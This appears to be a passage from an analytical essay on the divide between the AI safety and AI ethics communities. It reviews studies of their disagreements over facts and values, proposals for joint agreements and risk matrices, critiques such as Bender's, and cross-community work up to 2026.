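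- **The Pragmatic Safety Establishment** expects human-level AI within five to ten years and thinks testing and strong institutions can control the danger.
- **The High P(doom)ers** expect superintelligence to kill everyone by default and want an international moratorium. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)
- **The Frontier Capability Maximizers** want to build ever larger systems and fix safety problems along the way.
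- **The Open Source Democratizers** fear the power of a few closed laboratories and want models released openly.
- **The Paradigm Skeptics** doubt that language models will lead to human-level AI and want more attention for present harms.

This classification divides AI safety into two groups that disagree about whether the laboratories should carry on at all. It has no separate cluster for AI ethics, whose concerns fall under the sceptics, along with those of cognitive scientists and roboticists who doubt language models on technical grounds. Someone who thinks human-level AI is close but worries mainly about discrimination would be hard to place.

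Brooks's hand-picked starting accounts probably influenced this result, since people whom their network seldom followed had little chance of being included. Ethics researchers who had moved to Mastodon or Bluesky would also have left fewer recent tweets to analyse.

Dupuis looked outside this circle and compared posts about AI on Bluesky, where many users lean left, with posts on Truth Social, where many lean right. He found that Bluesky users mostly dismissed AI as hype and ridiculed warnings about superintelligence. Truth Social users were more divided, and some cited Eliezer Yudkowsky in good faith. Users of both platforms distrusted technology billionaires and feared surveillance and deepfakes.

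The article says that 64 percent of claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, compared with 15 percent on Truth Social. A reader pointed out that the accompanying graph seemed to show 64 percent of Bluesky claims as only *somewhat* negative. Dupuis thanked him, called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory" and said it wasn't rigorous enough to support hard conclusions. He was more confident that Bluesky had hardly any positive posts about AI. If that is right, a quarrel among researchers could still turn into one between political parties, and Dupuis thinks this would make it harder to build a broad coalition to hold AI companies to account.

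### Facts or values?

Evidence might eventually bring the two communities together if they disagree about facts, but a disagreement about values would need bargaining. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to separate these two kinds of disagreement by analysing what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk up to March 2026. They used language models to break each argument into premises and label each one as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises on which the two could not both be right.

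On existential risk, this gave 9,182 pairs, 82 percent of which reached contradictory conclusions. The table compares the topics the speakers discussed with their root disagreements, which are the ones that would remain if all the others were settled. It omits definitions, which mattered little here.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
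| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

The study compares optimists with pessimists, a different division from ethics versus safety. LeCun and Emily Bender both reject the extinction scenarios, but they want very different things from AI companies. Podcast guests also tend to leave their values unspoken, so the software inferred 42.5 percent of the value judgements and may have missed others.

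Still, the results support the view that the argument about extinction is mostly about facts. The argument about priorities is harder to settle that way. According to *Views on AI aren't binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, safety research mainly reflects utilitarian values and tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones, while ethics research gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

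One way to test how deep the division runs is to imagine each side changing its mind about the facts. An ethics researcher who came to believe that AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade would surely start to worry about extinction. But a safety advocate who came to believe that the chance was zero might well turn to pandemics or malaria instead of biased hiring software. Different forecasts could therefore explain most of the disagreement about extinction, but agreeing on the forecasts could still leave the two sides divided over how much priority to give problems like biased hiring software.

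### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

Attempts to bring the two communities together began before the main clashes on Twitter. Baum (2016) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that both would struggle as long as researchers built AI for its own sake. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that it was a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected. They said people concerned with the long term should care about the rules and collaborations set up for today's problems, because these could affect how later problems turn out. Researchers on privacy or bias, in turn, could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

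In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They proposed asking separately how capable the AI systems are, when their effects will occur, and how certain and how extreme those effects are. For example, neither label would describe a researcher's worry about an extreme but uncertain harm from a system that already exists.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) made the most developed early proposal. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example, since governments with incompatible philosophies could all accept it. They recommended such agreements when a problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon.

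They suggested four areas for joint work: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection against disinformation, and protection against hidden surveillance and manipulation. In the last area, two people could vote for the same privacy law for different reasons. One might want to stop companies from steering customers without their knowledge, while the other might fear that a future government could use the same tools to fix its values in place for every later generation.

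Stix and Maas used historical examples to argue for unity. Nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public dispute in 2003 that reduced their field to a caricature. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, won over officials and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. These cases are suggestive, but a few examples cannot show that unity determined the outcomes. The arms-control campaign also had a single treaty to aim for, while AI researchers did not.

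Their own list of drawbacks is more persuasive. An agreement that leaves the reasons open may break down once the technology changes, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also end the conversation before the two sides have found a policy they would both prefer. The worst outcome would be agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development" that commits nobody to anything.

Agreement proved difficult later, when groups concerned with AI ethics took different sides on California's SB 1047, a bill that required outside audits. People who support the same rule in principle may disagree about which systems it should cover, often because they support it for different reasons.

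### A shared list of risks

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, wanted both sides to use a risk matrix, a grid that companies already use to plot dangers by likelihood and impact. In their illustration, runaway AI is unlikely but would have an enormous impact, whereas biased software is almost certain but does less damage overall. They compared this to a chemical company where one executive warns about spills, another warns about the long-term future of the business, and a competent board would plan for both.

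The method also allows a company to tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Critics of the extinction statement could therefore acknowledge the danger and argue for tolerating it for now, a position the other side could at least discuss.

The grid's weakness is that the parties disagree about where to put each risk. Many safety advocates would reject the label "unlikely" for runaway AI, and many ethics researchers would object to a grid that makes discrimination look like the smaller problem. Sætra and Danaher say their placements are only hypothetical. They also recognise a deeper objection, that measuring risks this way is political because somebody has to decide which ones to include.

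Sætra and Danaher doubted that Bender, Timnit Gebru or Émile Torres would fill in a matrix with people who fear that AI could cause human extinction. Bender had called such people "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Sætra and Danaher did see a slim chance that the two sides could agree on a few measures, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military AI.

### The false binary

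Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argued that the idea of two camps was itself harmful. Political scientists have found that conflicts become more destructive when people sort themselves into groups that agree on everything, because fewer people can then explain one side to the other. Opinions on AI still cut across political groups. Both the left and the right include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not.

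Bristow and colleagues recommend five ways to keep it like this:

- Governments and other institutions can give different teams responsibility for different risks, so that nobody has to choose between them.
- People from several fields can work on joint recommendations, as signatories did in an open letter against nonconsensual deepfakes.
- Researchers can test disputed claims, including the claim that the two communities compete for attention and money.
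- Individuals can say so publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own.
- Organisations can ask members of the public what they want from AI systems.

The fourth takes the least effort and is perhaps the most useful on platforms like Twitter. An ethics researcher who admits that some recent progress in AI is real will convince more of her colleagues than a safety advocate could. But she risks losing standing among them, and Bristow and colleagues offer little to protect her from that.

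They are too optimistic about the first. Dividing the work between separate teams settles who does it but not how much money each team gets, so the dispute over priorities would move to the people who set the budget.

Calling the division a "false binary" also goes slightly too far. Bristow and colleagues themselves list real differences in values, academic background and beliefs about rogue AI. They are right that sorting people into two camps describes their opinions poorly, but that doesn't make the camps imaginary, since people can belong to a community and argue on its behalf without holding all its typical views.

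### Bender's objection

Bender titled a July 2023 essay "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", denying that the two sides had ever belonged together. The word "schism" implies that they were once united, and anyone who offers to heal a schism assumes that they belong together.

She has a good case on the history, since the two communities grew up separately and were never one movement. Many people had worked on algorithmic bias for years before the extinction statement made headlines. Sætra and Danaher report that Bender saw the people issuing such warnings as powerful latecomers who overlooked this work.

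According to Bristow and colleagues, Bender argued in her essay that AI safety's concerns were out of touch with reality, contained nothing of value and had their roots in eugenics. She also argued that wealthy people fear extinction in particular because AI will probably hurt everybody else before it hurts them. A wealthy person need not worry, for example, that an algorithm will cut off their benefits or send the police to the wrong address.

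If Bender is right about all this, bridging the division has drawbacks that its supporters tend to overlook. Researchers who spent years documenting harms would lend their reputation to better-funded people with worse ideas, and would weaken their own sound position by compromising with a worthless one.

Two groups that were never united can still cooperate, for example by supporting the same law on audits. The agreements Stix and Maas proposed are meant for people who differ on fundamentals. Bender's point about wealth may explain why some people worry more about extinction than about parole scores, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real, just as explaining a billionaire's fear of nuclear war wouldn't show whether nuclear war is likely.

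The claim that AI safety contains nothing of value is also hard to reconcile with Bender's thread on the pause letter four months earlier, in which she accepted several of the letter's proposals. Even if ethics researchers had made some of those proposals first, the two sides wanted some of the same rules.

Bristow and colleagues believe that only a minority oppose bridging the divide, but they cite no survey to support this, and they withheld references to those opponents to protect individuals. They add that some ethics researchers would cooperate on the condition that safety advocates acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Safety advocates could accept this without giving up much, since many already complain that fear of AI has helped the leading laboratories raise money.

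### Joint work and old positions in 2026

Some researchers had begun to build a field between AI ethics and AI safety. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argued that AI safety's technical agenda was inadequate by itself, and noted that companies were investing in it while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems. Others used the name "sociotechnical AI safety" for work that brings social science into AI safety. In 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still found it unclear how this work differs in practice from ordinary AI safety.

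The clearest sign of joint work is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose annual conference attracts people from both communities. Roytburg and Miller presented their study as a challenge to the association, and pointed out that even its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments on how people react to chatbots. They recruited mainly through the association's 2026 conference. Researchers from all backgrounds thought AI safety and ethics needed more such research, but those with technical specialities valued it less than others did and collaborated less across disciplines. The survey probably understates the distance between the communities as a whole, because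 people who attend a joint conference are likely to be more open to the other side than those who stay away.

This division differs in kind from the one on Twitter, because a machine-learning researcher may not object to an interviewer's politics and still not know how to use 17 interviews as evidence. But several technical researchers in the study shared the ethics community's doubts about benchmarks, and complained that the usual tests do not capture what harm means to the people who suffer it.

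Positions outside the universities have shifted less. In 2025 AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in automated decisions, published *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp. They wrote that they took both current and long-term risks seriously, but rejected a focus on superintelligence and "longtermist abstractions". A safety advocate who cares about people now alive could accept much of this, but not the advice to stop concentrating on superintelligence.

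Among the best-known critics, Arvind Narayanan had dropped the distraction claim by 2025, but Bender was still making it in May 2026. That November, Silva and Oduro revived the charge that AI safety has roots in eugenics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging the divide but accept that this is sometimes the wrong choice. They write that a compromise could weaken regulation when the two sides want incompatible things, and that separate communities may notice problems a merged one would miss.
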